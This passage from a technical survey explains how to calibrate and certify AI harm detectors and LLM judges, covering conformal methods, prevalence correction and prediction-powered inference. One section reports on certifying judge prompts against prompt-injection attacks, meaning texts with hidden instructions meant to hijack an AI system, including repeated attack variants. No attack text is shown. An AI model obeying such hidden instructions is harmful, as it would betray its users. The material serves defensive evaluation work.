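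### Newer guard models

Lek and colleagues measured calibration for a later generation of guard models, averaged over seven benchmarks. These are some of their results without any repair:

| Guard model | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8% | 0.35 |
| NemoGuard | 12.6% | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 1.69 |
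| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 |

Newer models are not always better calibrated. Llama Guard 4 does worse than Llama Guard 3 on both ECE and log loss. Its ECE is almost the same as NemoGuard's, but its log loss is more than three times as high, which suggests that it makes some extremely confident mistakes. For comparison, a detector that scored every item 0.5 would have a log loss of 0.69.

The researchers' own model, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of the text and compares how well it can fill them in when told that the text is unsafe and when told that it is safe, rather than predicting an answer word. Every word contributes to the score, which may be why the score is less prone to sudden jumps. But the other models also differ from LLaDA-Guard in training data and design. When the researchers compared the two scoring methods within LLaDA-Guard, they reported how well each detected harm but not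 how well each was calibrated, so the cause of its lower ECE is still uncertain.

### Better probabilities, same verdicts

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as judges on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. Roughly half of the items were harmful. The models' average confidence was 94%, and their average accuracy was 74%. For each model, Hu fitted a temperature on half of the items and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half, over 20 random splits.

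| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% | 19% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% | 15% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% | 40% | 10% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% | 10% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% | 85% | 8% |

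The last two columns are the same before and after the repair. Dividing every gap by the same positive number keeps the items in order and leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so no verdict at a threshold of 0.5 changes. Any other threshold has to change with the scores to keep the same verdicts. With a temperature of 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, so a threshold of 0.75 now flags the same items that 0.9 flagged before. Leaving the threshold at 0.9 after the repair would flag fewer items and miss more harm.

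Temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama-3.1-8B by two thirds, so its scores now better reflect how unreliable its verdicts are. It is still a poor detector because it flags 85% of harmless items.

Hu also simulated sending the least confident half of the verdicts to human reviewers. For Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate on the remaining half was 4.4%, compared with 13.6% on all items. For OLMo-2-7B it was 24.7%, compared with 32.2%, although that model had one of the lowest ECEs before the repair. Which items go to review depends only on the order of the confidence values, so temperature scaling can't change these results. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) reports a similar result for a program that decides which cases a simpler model can safely handle. In one setting, isotonic regression cut the program's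 ECE from 18.4% to 4.8%, but the share of cases it could hand over fell from 45% to 40%.

The six models are small or mid-sized and much less capable than the best available. Hu did not fit temperatures to the four guard models in the study. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer judge, doesn't reveal the probabilities of its answer words, so Hu could record only the confidence it stated on a scale of 1 to 10. In the six open models, stated confidence had a lower ECE than the uncorrected word probabilities, but it was worse at identifying the verdicts most likely to be wrong.

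What a calibrated score does offer is a threshold based on costs. Flagging an item is worthwhile when the expected cost of letting it through is higher than the expected cost of a false alarm, which is when

score > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. A company doesn't need to search for a threshold, and it can set a different one for each type of harm. The formula gives the wrong threshold if the scores are uncalibrated or are calibrated for the wrong prevalence, such as those from Hu's half-harmful set.

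### Adjusting a score to a new prevalence

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, a change in prevalence affects only the starting odds, as long as the likelihood ratios are the same in the new traffic as in the labelled sample. Dividing out the old starting odds and multiplying by the new ones gives

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence / (1 − new prevalence)) / (old prevalence / (1 − old prevalence))

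On a balanced set, the odds of harm before seeing an item are 1 to 1. A calibrated score of 0.9 raises them to 9 to 1, a factor of 9. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99, so the same score raises them to 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. That is a probability of 1/12, or about 0.08.

The adjustment amounts to adding a constant to *z*, in this case −4.6, so it also keeps the ranking. LLaDA-Guard's scores need it too, because the formula that turns them into probabilities assumes safe and unsafe text are equally common.

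At 1% prevalence, an item needs a balanced-set score of 0.99 to be more likely harmful than not, and at 0.1% it needs 0.999, so small errors at the top of the scale matter a great deal. By the rule of three, confirming that fewer than 1 in 1,000 items with such scores are harmless would take about 3,000 labelled examples, more than most safety benchmarks contain. For rare harm, it is safer to label a sample of high-scoring items from real traffic and count how many are harmful.

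### When the new prevalence is unknown

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a way in 2002 to estimate the new prevalence and adjust the scores together, using only unlabelled items from the new traffic:

1. Start with the prevalence of the labelled sample.
2. Adjust every new item's score to the current estimate of prevalence, using the odds formula.
3. Take the average of the adjusted scores as the next estimate.
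4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

The procedure uses the expectation–maximisation algorithm to search for the prevalence that makes the observed scores most probable. Like batch calibration, it averages scores over unlabelled items, but it treats a low average as evidence that harm is rare rather than as a bias to remove.

Suppose a detector gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1, both calibrated on a balanced set. In new traffic, 26% of items score 0.9. The average score gives a first estimate of prevalence, 0.26 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 0.1, or 30.8%. Adjusting the scores to that prevalence lowers them to 0.80 and 0.05, and their average gives a second estimate of 24.3%. Adjusting the original scores to each new estimate in turn gives 21.9%, 20.8% and 20.4%, and the estimates settle at 20%. At that prevalence, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 0.69.

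The method depends heavily on good calibration. If the same detector were overconfident and gave scores of 0.99 and 0.01 to the same items, the estimate would settle at 25.5% instead of 20%. The error is much worse when harm is rare. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, about 10% of items would get the higher score, nearly all of them false alarms, and the estimate would be 9.3%.

Calibrated scores don't help if harmless items in the new traffic tend to score higher than those in the labelled sample. Suppose 12% of them get the higher score instead of 10%. The method can't distinguish extra false alarms from extra harm, so it would estimate a prevalence of 2.6% when the true prevalence is 0.1%.

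## Conformal methods and the guarantees they give

Conformal methods set a threshold using only how a new item's score ranks among the scores of labelled items. They don't treat scores as probabilities, so they work even with a badly calibrated detector. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing them in the late 1990s. The guarantees hold for any detector and any number of labelled items, but they cover less than a phrase like "95% guaranteed" suggests.

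### Ranking a new item among old ones

Suppose a company has 99 harmful items, and one more arrives. If all 100 come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to have any rank when the items are sorted by the detector's score. Statisticians call such items exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but new attacks written to get past the detector are not.

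The new item therefore has a 5% chance of being among the five lowest of the 100. The company sorts its 99 scores and flags everything at or above the fifth-lowest. A new harmful item is missed only if it scores below that threshold, which would put it among the five lowest of the 100, so the expected miss rate is 5%, or less if some scores are tied.

With *n* dirty items and a limit α on the miss rate, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where

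k = (n + 1) × α, rounded down

The 1 stands for the new item. If *k* is zero, there are too few dirty items, and the only safe choice is to flag everything. A 1% limit needs at least 99 dirty items.

This procedure is called split conformal prediction because it keeps the labelled items, or calibration set, separate from the detector's training data. It works equally well when the calibration items are clean. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) used non-toxic Wikipedia discussion comments to set a threshold that limited a toxicity scorer's false-positive rate to 10%. At that threshold, the scorer caught 70% of the toxic comments.

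### The average and the threshold in hand

The 5% in the example is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. As with the plain quantile, the threshold from any one set may do better or worse than 5%.

Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for how the miss rate varies between calibration sets. With 99 dirty items and the threshold set at the fifth-lowest score, the miss rate follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution, which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets give a miss rate above 5%, and one in twenty gives a miss rate above 9%. With 999 dirty items and the threshold at the 50th-lowest score, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. They consider about 1,000 items enough for most purposes.

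The umbrella algorithm gives a stronger guarantee, which applies to the specific threshold chosen. To give 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, it would set the threshold at the second-lowest of the same 99 scores instead of the fifth-lowest. This lowers the average miss rate to 2% but adds false alarms. It also requires at least 59 dirty items, compared with 19 for a 5% limit that only has to hold on average.

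### Sending unclear items to a person

Conformal prediction can also return a set of plausible labels instead of one verdict. For a harm detector, this means setting one threshold on dirty items and another on clean items. In the earlier example with 1,000 clean and 200 dirty items, limiting misses to about 5% gives a threshold of 0.4, and limiting false alarms to 1% gives 0.8:

| Score | Plausible labels | Action | Clean items | Dirty items |
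|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | harmless | pass | 85% | 5% |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | both | send to a person | 14% | 20% |
| 0.8 or above | harmful | block | 1% | 75% |

If a detector separates the two classes very well, the threshold from the dirty items can be higher than the one from the clean items. Items that score between the two thresholds then fit neither label and should also go to a person.

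The guarantee doesn't limit how many requests go to human reviewers. Of 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, about 14,000 would go to reviewers, including 20 of the harmful ones. The guarantee also limits the error rate among truly harmful requests and among truly harmless ones, but not among the detector's automatic verdicts. The detector would block 75 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so only 7% of its blocks would be correct.

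*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) applies abstention to a judge that picks the best of several answers. The judge first produces a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people would prefer. It names a winner only if a second test certifies the choice, and otherwise it abstains or passes the case on.

### Conformal risk control

So far, the detector has either caught an item or missed it. A detector that marks unsupported sentences in a long answer can catch some and miss others, so a better measure is the share it misses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the ranking argument to losses of this kind. The loss must have a maximum *B*, and it must never rise as the detector becomes more cautious. If a higher λ means more caution, the method chooses the smallest λ for which

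(n × average loss at λ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next item is then at most α. The formula assumes that the unseen item has the worst possible loss. With 99 dirty items, a loss of 1 for each miss and a limit of 5%, it allows four misses, so the threshold is again the fifth-lowest score.

This guarantee is also an average. One test used 1,000 calibration images to limit the average share of polyp pixels that a model missed in medical images to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits probably went over 10%. Results can vary far more between individual items. For example, a detector that finds every unsupported sentence in nine answers and none in the tenth has an average loss of 10%.

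*C-SafeGen* (2026) applies conformal risk control to language model text. The method can bound the safety risk of a given configuration or find configurations that meet a given risk limit.

The condition on the loss excludes some useful measures, such as precision. Raising a threshold usually increases precision, but it can lower it by removing more true alarms than false ones. For losses like this, the researchers prove that the formula can fail, with an expected loss close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to these losses.

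### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the condition by testing each possible setting of a detector separately. For a yes-or-no error, such as a missed attack, the steps are:

1. List *N* candidate settings without looking at the calibration set.
2. Count the errors *k* that each setting makes on the *n* calibration items, and calculate the chance of seeing *k* errors or fewer if its true error rate were exactly α. This chance is the *p*-value.
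3. Certify every setting whose *p*-value is at most δ/N.
4. Choose any certified setting, such as the one with the fewest false alarms.

The *p*-value is

p = Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j)

With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting has an error rate of at most α. As with the umbrella algorithm, this guarantee applies to the particular setting a team chooses. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by *N*, the number of candidate settings, because a bad setting is more likely to pass by luck when there are many candidates. With thresholds, a team can usually avoid this correction because it knows beforehand which ones are more cautious. It tests them from most to least cautious, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure.

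Learn then Test can limit the error rate among just the verdicts a detector gives with high confidence, which conformal risk control can't do because that rate may rise or fall as the threshold increases. It can also control several error rates at once. If no setting passes, it returns none, and the team has to find a better detector, collect more data or accept a higher error limit.

### Certifying the prompt of an LLM judge

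For a judge that returns only a verdict, the settings can be different prompts instead of numbers. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) search for a prompt that blocks few harmless requests while keeping the judge's missed-attack rate below a certified limit.

The first method, CPS, uses an existing program to write 20 candidate prompts from training data. It then runs the judge with each prompt on a separate labelled set and applies Learn then Test with 90% confidence. Of the prompts that pass, it chooses the one that blocks the fewest harmless items. The test is stricter when the set contains fewer attacks. To be certified for a 10% limit on missed attacks, a prompt can miss at most 5 of 149 attacks (3.4%), but about 7% of 903.

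The second method, CRISP, writes new prompts in response to earlier results. In each round it tries to rewrite one prompt to block fewer harmless items and another to miss fewer attacks. If the search could see every result on the certification set, it would gradually fit its prompts to that set and the guarantee would fail. CRISP therefore uses the training data first to reject weak prompts. When it consults the certification set, it receives only confirmation that its training estimate was conservative enough or a rounded figure. The search stops after a fixed number of these consultations.

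The researchers tested both methods on BIPIA, a set of texts in which some contain hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system. These are the results on items that played no part in writing or choosing the prompts:

| Judge | Certified limit on missed attacks | CPS: attacks missed | CPS: harmless blocked | CRISP: attacks missed | CRISP: harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 6% | 16% | 2% | 42% |
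| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 12% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 25% | 12% | 20% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | none certified | – | 1% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | none certified | – | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 17% | 14% | 18% | 11% |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit. The researchers also repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random divisions of the data with a 20% limit. CRISP certified a prompt in 49 of them, and all 49 met the limit on the test items. These prompts missed 9% of attacks on average, so the certificates are more cautious than they need to be.

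That caution leads to more false alarms. With GPT-5.4 mini, the plain starting prompt missed 38% of attacks and blocked 7% of harmless texts, while the CRISP prompt certified for a 10% limit blocked 22% of harmless texts. With GPT-4o mini, two prompts certified for the same limit blocked 16% and 42%, so a buyer can learn little about the false-alarm rate from the certificate alone. False alarms were less frequent on Deepset, a smaller set of direct attacks, where GPT-5.4 mini blocked 6% of harmless requests at the 10% limit and 1% at the 20% limit. CRISP found a certifiable prompt in all twelve combinations of judge, dataset and limit, while CPS found none in four of them.

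About half of the test items are attacks, a far higher share than in most traffic. If 1 request in 1,000 were an attack, the GPT-5.4 mini prompt certified for a 20% limit on BIPIA would block about 170 harmless requests for each attack it caught.

The certificate covers one attempt per attack, with attacks drawn from the same mix as the labelled set. The researchers separately tried up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks against GPT-4o mini. Uncertified prompts from two other optimisers eventually let through about 80% of the attacks, while CRISP's prompt for the 10% limit let through no more than 7%. That prompt also blocks 42% of harmless texts, which probably explains much of its resistance. With only 30 attacks tested, the true share it lets through could still be around 20%.

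### Removing claims from an answer

An answer with one hallucination may also contain many true claims, which a company loses if it blocks the whole answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete doubtful claims until what remains meets a target. They call the method conformal factuality:

1. A language model splits each answer into claims and scores each one, for example by counting how many of five other answers to the same question contain it.
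2. People label the claims in a calibration set of *n* answers. For each answer, the method finds the lowest threshold at which, there and at every stricter threshold, all remaining claims are true.
3. It sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one at rank (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. In a new answer, it deletes the claims that score below this threshold and merges the rest into a text.

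Suppose an answer has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2, and only the one that scores 3 is false. The threshold has to be above 3 to remove it, which also removes the true claim that scores 2. With 49 calibration answers and a target of 80%, the method uses the 40th-lowest of their thresholds. By the same ranking argument as before, a new answer filtered at that threshold has at least an 80% chance of containing no false claims.

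Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 GPT-4 answers for each of three tasks. For biographies, their method deleted about half of the claims, and the share of answers without a false claim rose from under a third to about 80%. For questions typed into a search engine, it deleted a quarter of the claims, and the share rose by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by deleting only about a tenth of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, it removed his date of birth and award nominations but kept his career.

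The results varied a lot because only 50 answers were labelled. When the researchers repeatedly split these answers in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 points. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) explains that the number of claims that remain after filtering depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones and on how many false claims the answer originally contained.

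Deleting claims one by one can remove a step that later steps rely on. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Rubin-Toles and colleagues that uses a graph of the dependencies between claims and requires the remaining claims to form a coherent argument. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method needs the true dependencies, which may not be available. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead samples whole answers whose claims have high enough scores. At the same target, the sampled answers were more useful than filtered ones, especially when the claims depended on each other.

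Some later methods give different guarantees. *IntroConformal* (2026) deals with answers about images and limits the expected share of false claims among those kept, so an acceptable answer can still contain a false claim. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) returns a set of answers that probably includes at least one correct answer, but the user still has to work out which.

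In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested conformal filtering on language models that could consult reference texts. At high factuality targets, the filter often deleted every claim, and the usual measure counts an empty answer as factual. They propose also reporting the share of answers that are not empty and whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.

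They then replaced a quarter of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and factuality fell well below the target. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration set restored factuality but left many more answers empty. An entailment checker scored claims at least as well as much larger language models with less than a hundredth of the computation, which should help companies with small budgets.

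The more answers are wrong, the fewer any filter can release within a given error limit. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are wrong, and at most 20% of the released answers may be wrong. Even a filter that identified every error could release only the 20 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, and would have to withhold the other 75. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that its methods could certify nothing on a question set with an 80% error rate, even with a limit of 20%.

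### Limits that a useless detector can meet

A detector can avoid missing any harm by flagging everything. Even a detector with random scores satisfies a 5% limit on misses, because its threshold will flag about 95% of all items, harmful or not. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee always holds but its usefulness depends on the scores. A certified miss rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

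A guarantee about all traffic can fail in the opposite direction, because when harm is rare, a detector can label 95% of requests correctly without ever flagging anything. Setting a separate limit for each true label, as in the example with 99 dirty items, avoids this problem and gives what is called a class-conditional guarantee. This requires enough items of the rarer class. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding 99 harmful items in random traffic would take about 99,000 labels.

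### Separate limits for each type of harm

An overall limit on misses, like an overall sensitivity figure, depends on the mix of harmful requests. If 10% of them are cyberattacks, a detector that misses every cyberattack and nothing else still meets a 10% limit.

One reply is to run the procedure separately for each type. Each type then needs its own dirty items, and these are the minimum numbers:

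| Limit on the miss rate | How it holds | Dirty items per type | For ten types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | on average | 19 | 190 |
| 5% | 95% confidence for each type | 59 | 590 |
| 5% | 95% confidence for all ten at once | 104 | 1,040 |
| 1% | on average | 99 | 990 |
| 1% | 95% confidence for each type | 299 | 2,990 |
| 1% | 95% confidence for all ten at once | 528 | 5,280 |

Karne's 37 requests about cyberattacks would be enough to limit the miss rate to 5% on average, but not with 95% confidence. At the minimum set size, the threshold is the lowest score in the set, so a single odd item can lower it and cause many false alarms. The average guarantee is also very loose at its minimum of 19 items, where the standard deviation of the miss rate is almost 5 percentage points, about as large as the limit.

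Separate thresholds are easy to apply when the group can be identified from the request, as its language can, but the type of harm is usually unknown until someone has judged the item. A detector with a single score can still stay within every limit by using the lowest of the ten thresholds, but the type that is hardest to detect will then determine its false-positive rate.

Groups can also overlap, since one request may be in Spanish, about medicine and very long. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 extension of conformal factuality by Cherian and colleagues that gives guarantees across subgroups of prompts. But someone still has to choose the subgroups. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a useful limit for every possible request.

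### Mislabelled items in the calibration set

The ranking argument depends on comparing a new harmful item with items that people labelled harmful. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) points out that if some labels are wrong, the guarantee formally applies only to new items labelled in the same way. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) finds that wrong labels usually make conformal methods too cautious, with exceptions when the errors are adversarial, and argues that these methods are generally safe to use despite wrong labels.

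The effect of labeling errors on a harm detector depends on their direction. Harmless items mislabeled as harmful tend to have low scores, so including them in the calibration set lowers the threshold. If 5 of the 99 calibration items labeled harmful are really harmless and have the five lowest scores, the detector will flag nearly everything that scores like them, which causes false alarms but no extra misses.

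Harmful items that labellers overlook are more dangerous, because they never enter the set of items labelled harmful. Suppose labellers overlook 5% of harmful items, and the detector also misses all of these because the harm is well hidden. A threshold that misses 5% of the items labelled harmful would then miss 9.75% of all harmful items.

*Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to recover the correct threshold from mislabelled data when the rate of labelling errors is known. The correction assumes that items with the same true label are equally likely to be mislabelled. People are more likely to mislabel well-hidden harm than obvious harm, so a company can't rely on this correction for the items its detector is most likely to miss.

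## Estimating the true rate of harm from imperfect verdicts

Conformal methods limit how often a detector errs on single items. Estimating how often a model produces harmful outputs is a different problem. Even a detector that makes many mistakes can help estimate this rate if labelled items show how often it makes each kind of mistake.

### Removing the errors from the reported rate

The earlier formula for a detector's reported rate of harm, which adds up the harm it catches and its false alarms, can be rearranged as

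reported rate = false-positive rate + prevalence × (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For a model that never does any harm, the reported rate equals the false-positive rate. Each percentage point of real harm then adds a bit less than a point. Solving for prevalence gives

estimated prevalence = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and it now carries their names.

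The denominator, sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is Youden's J. The correction divides by J because a classifier's errors shrink the measured differences between populations. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on AI-designed drugs, derives this for two groups scored by one classifier. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the false-positive terms cancel, and the reported difference is the true difference times J. For example, suppose a classifier with a J of 0.81 gives reported harm rates of about 20% and 28% for two models whose true rates are 5% and 15%. Dividing the 8-point gap by J gives about 10 points, the true difference.

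The formula fails when a test's J is zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a test gives the same reported rate whatever the prevalence, so the rate contains no information about prevalence. The formula still works for a test that is worse than chance, because a test that is reliably wrong is informative.

Take the HarmBench classifier, with the sensitivity of 0.974 and specificity of 0.84 from Gao's counts, and suppose it flags 20% of 10,000 outputs from a new model. The estimate is

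(0.20 − 0.16) / (0.974 − 0.16) = 0.049

So about 5% of the outputs are harmful, and roughly three quarters of the flags are false alarms.

The correction tends to matter most where reported rates are low. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. With those error rates, a reported rate of 5% is corrected to 2.1%, while a reported rate of 20% stays at 20% because the misses and false alarms cancel at that rate.

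### Why multiplying by precision gives a different answer

Gao suggests a simpler correction, which is to multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision. Here that gives 17%, which is too high because the precision of 0.835 was measured on a set in which 45% of the answers were harmful. At a prevalence of 5%, precision is only about 24%, and multiplying the reported rate of 20% by that gives about 5%, which agrees with the Rogan–Gladen estimate. But calculating that precision requires already knowing the prevalence.

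Precision scaling also ignores the harmful answers that a judge misses. This matters little for the HarmBench classifier, which misses very few. But Qwen2.5-7B flagged only 50 of the 596 HarmBench answers (8.4%), and multiplying by its precision of 0.94 lowers the estimate to 7.9%, while the true rate is 45%. Gao acknowledges that precision scaling can't fix low recall. The Rogan–Gladen formula returns 45% here, but that match is guaranteed because the reported rate and the error rates come from the same answers.

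### The margin of error

An estimate of 5% sounds precise, but the error rates behind it are themselves estimates. The variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate is approximately

[R(1 − R)/n + P² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − P)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / J²

where *R* is the reported rate among *n* judged outputs, *P* is the estimated prevalence, *Se* and *Sp* are the sensitivity and specificity, and *m₁* and *m₀* are the numbers of labelled harmful and harmless items. The square root is the standard error. Dividing by J stretches the random errors along with the real differences, so a weak detector gives a very uncertain estimate. At a J of 0.2, an error of one point in the reported rate becomes an error of five points in the estimate.

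In the example, the labelled set has 270 harmful and 326 harmless answers. The estimated rate of harm has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points and a 95% interval from 0.2% to 9.7%. Uncertainty about the specificity accounts for 96% of the variance, so judging a million outputs instead of 10,000 would hardly narrow the interval.

*Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) warns against treating a test's error rates as known. If we did so here, the interval would account only for sampling error in the reported rate and would shrink to between 4.0% and 5.9%, which is far too narrow.

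Even with all three sources of error included, the simple interval is unreliable. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that it performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lang and Reiczigel proposed an adjusted version in 2014, which Lee and colleagues recommend for LLM judges:

1. For each labelled class, add one correct verdict and one wrong one. For the judged outputs, add 1.92 flagged and 1.92 unflagged.
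2. Recalculate the estimate and its standard error from these adjusted counts.
3. Shift the estimate by 2 × 1.96² × [P × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ − (1 − P) × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀].
4. Go 1.96 standard errors up and down from there, and cut the interval off at 0% and 100%.

In the example, this gives an interval from 0% to 9.3%. Lee and colleagues tested the method in 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true rates, using a judge that misclassified 30% of one class and 10% of the other. With 200 labels, the adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw reported rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors roughly cancelled out.

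The corrected rate can depend heavily on a few labels, as a medical example shows. Edwards and colleagues applied the formula to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The specificity estimate comes from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If none of the 32 had tested positive, the corrected estimate would be 5.7%, and if two had, it would be below zero.

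### Harm that is too rare to measure this way

The 95% interval for the HarmBench classifier's false-positive rate is 12.4% to 20.3%, so a reported harm rate of 20% could consist entirely of false alarms. If 1% of outputs were harmful, they would add less than a percentage point to the reported rate, which is too little to distinguish from error in the false-positive rate estimated from the labelled set.

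More labels improve the estimate, but slowly. If the true rate is 1%, measuring it to within half a percentage point with this classifier takes about 30,000 labelled harmless items. People could reach the same margin without the classifier by labelling about 1,500 of the new outputs.

When the reported rate is lower than the measured false-positive rate, the estimate is negative. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (Rosin, Cole and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in a survey of Covid antibodies in North Carolina, and follows the usual practice of replacing negative estimates with zero. The estimate can also be above 100%, which happens when the reported rate is higher than the sensitivity.

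An estimate of zero should always be reported with its upper limit. If the HarmBench classifier flagged 14% of the 10,000 outputs, the formula would give −2.4%, which would be cut off at zero. The adjusted interval would run from 0% to 2.1%, so some harm is still plausible. If the classifier flagged only 10%, the whole interval would be below zero before the cut-off. This would suggest that the error rates don't fit the new outputs, perhaps because their harmless answers are easier to recognise, and the only good response would be to label some of the new outputs. Edwards and colleagues similarly treat impossible estimates as a possible sign that the validation data don't apply to the study.

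Anyone who averages estimates over several models should keep the negative values until after averaging. If none of the models does any harm, chance will push some estimates above zero and others below. Replacing only the negative ones with zero makes the average too high.

The formula can't give a useful estimate when a detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check with a reported failure rate of zero. The corrected estimate is zero or less, even though people had confirmed 23 defects.

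### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach skips sensitivity and specificity and measures the detector's average error directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the detector's average over a large set of outputs and subtract the error that it makes on a small labelled sample. For yes-or-no verdicts, the estimate is

share flagged in all outputs − (share flagged in the sample − share harmful in the sample)

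Suppose a company has 10,000 outputs, and its detector flags 20% of them. The company draws 596 outputs at random, and people find 36 of them harmful, or 6%. The detector flagged 131 of the same 596, or 22%, so it overstates the rate of harm in this sample by 16 percentage points. Subtracting 16 points from the 20% gives an estimate that 4% of all the outputs are harmful.

To get the margin of error, give each item a value of 1 if the detector flags it, and subtract 1 if people call it harmful. The 95% interval is then

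estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of these differences / labelled items + variance of the verdicts / judged outputs)

The method, often called PPI, requires no assumptions about how the detector works or what kind of mistakes it makes. It also works with scores in place of verdicts, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula needs categories. But the detector must not have been trained on the labelled items, and those items must be a random sample of the outputs in question. If the detector is poor, PPI can give a wider interval than the human labels alone.

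Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this last problem by adding a weight λ:

share harmful in the sample + λ × (share flagged in all outputs − share flagged in the sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the detector, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best weight is estimated from the data. When judged outputs vastly outnumber labelled ones, the best weight is close to the share of flagged outputs that are harmful minus the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful.

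If the detector in the example flagged 35 of the 36 harmful items, the weight is 35/131 − 1/465, or about 0.26. The flag rate is 2 points higher in the sample than in the full set, which suggests that the sample also contains slightly too much harm. PPI++ therefore lowers the human-labeled rate of 6% by about half a point, to 5.5%. Ordinary PPI lowers it by the full 2 points, although most of the extra flags are probably false alarms. The researchers conclude that PPI++ is essentially never worse than ordinary PPI or the labels alone.

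### What the labels and the new outputs must have in common

Each method assumes that something measured on the labelled sample is also true of the new outputs. Lee and colleagues list these assumptions for five methods. Conditional calibration, the only one not yet described, multiplies the flagged share by the precision and adds the share of outputs expected to be harmful but unflagged. The table applies all five methods to the earlier example, in which the HarmBench classifier flags 20% of a new model's outputs and the labelled sample is the 596 HarmBench answers.

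| Method | What must be the same in both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reported rate | nothing, but misses and false alarms must cancel | 20% |
| Human labels alone | prevalence | 45% |
| PPI | average error of the detector | 12% |
| Conditional calibration | share of harm among flagged items and among unflagged items | 19% |
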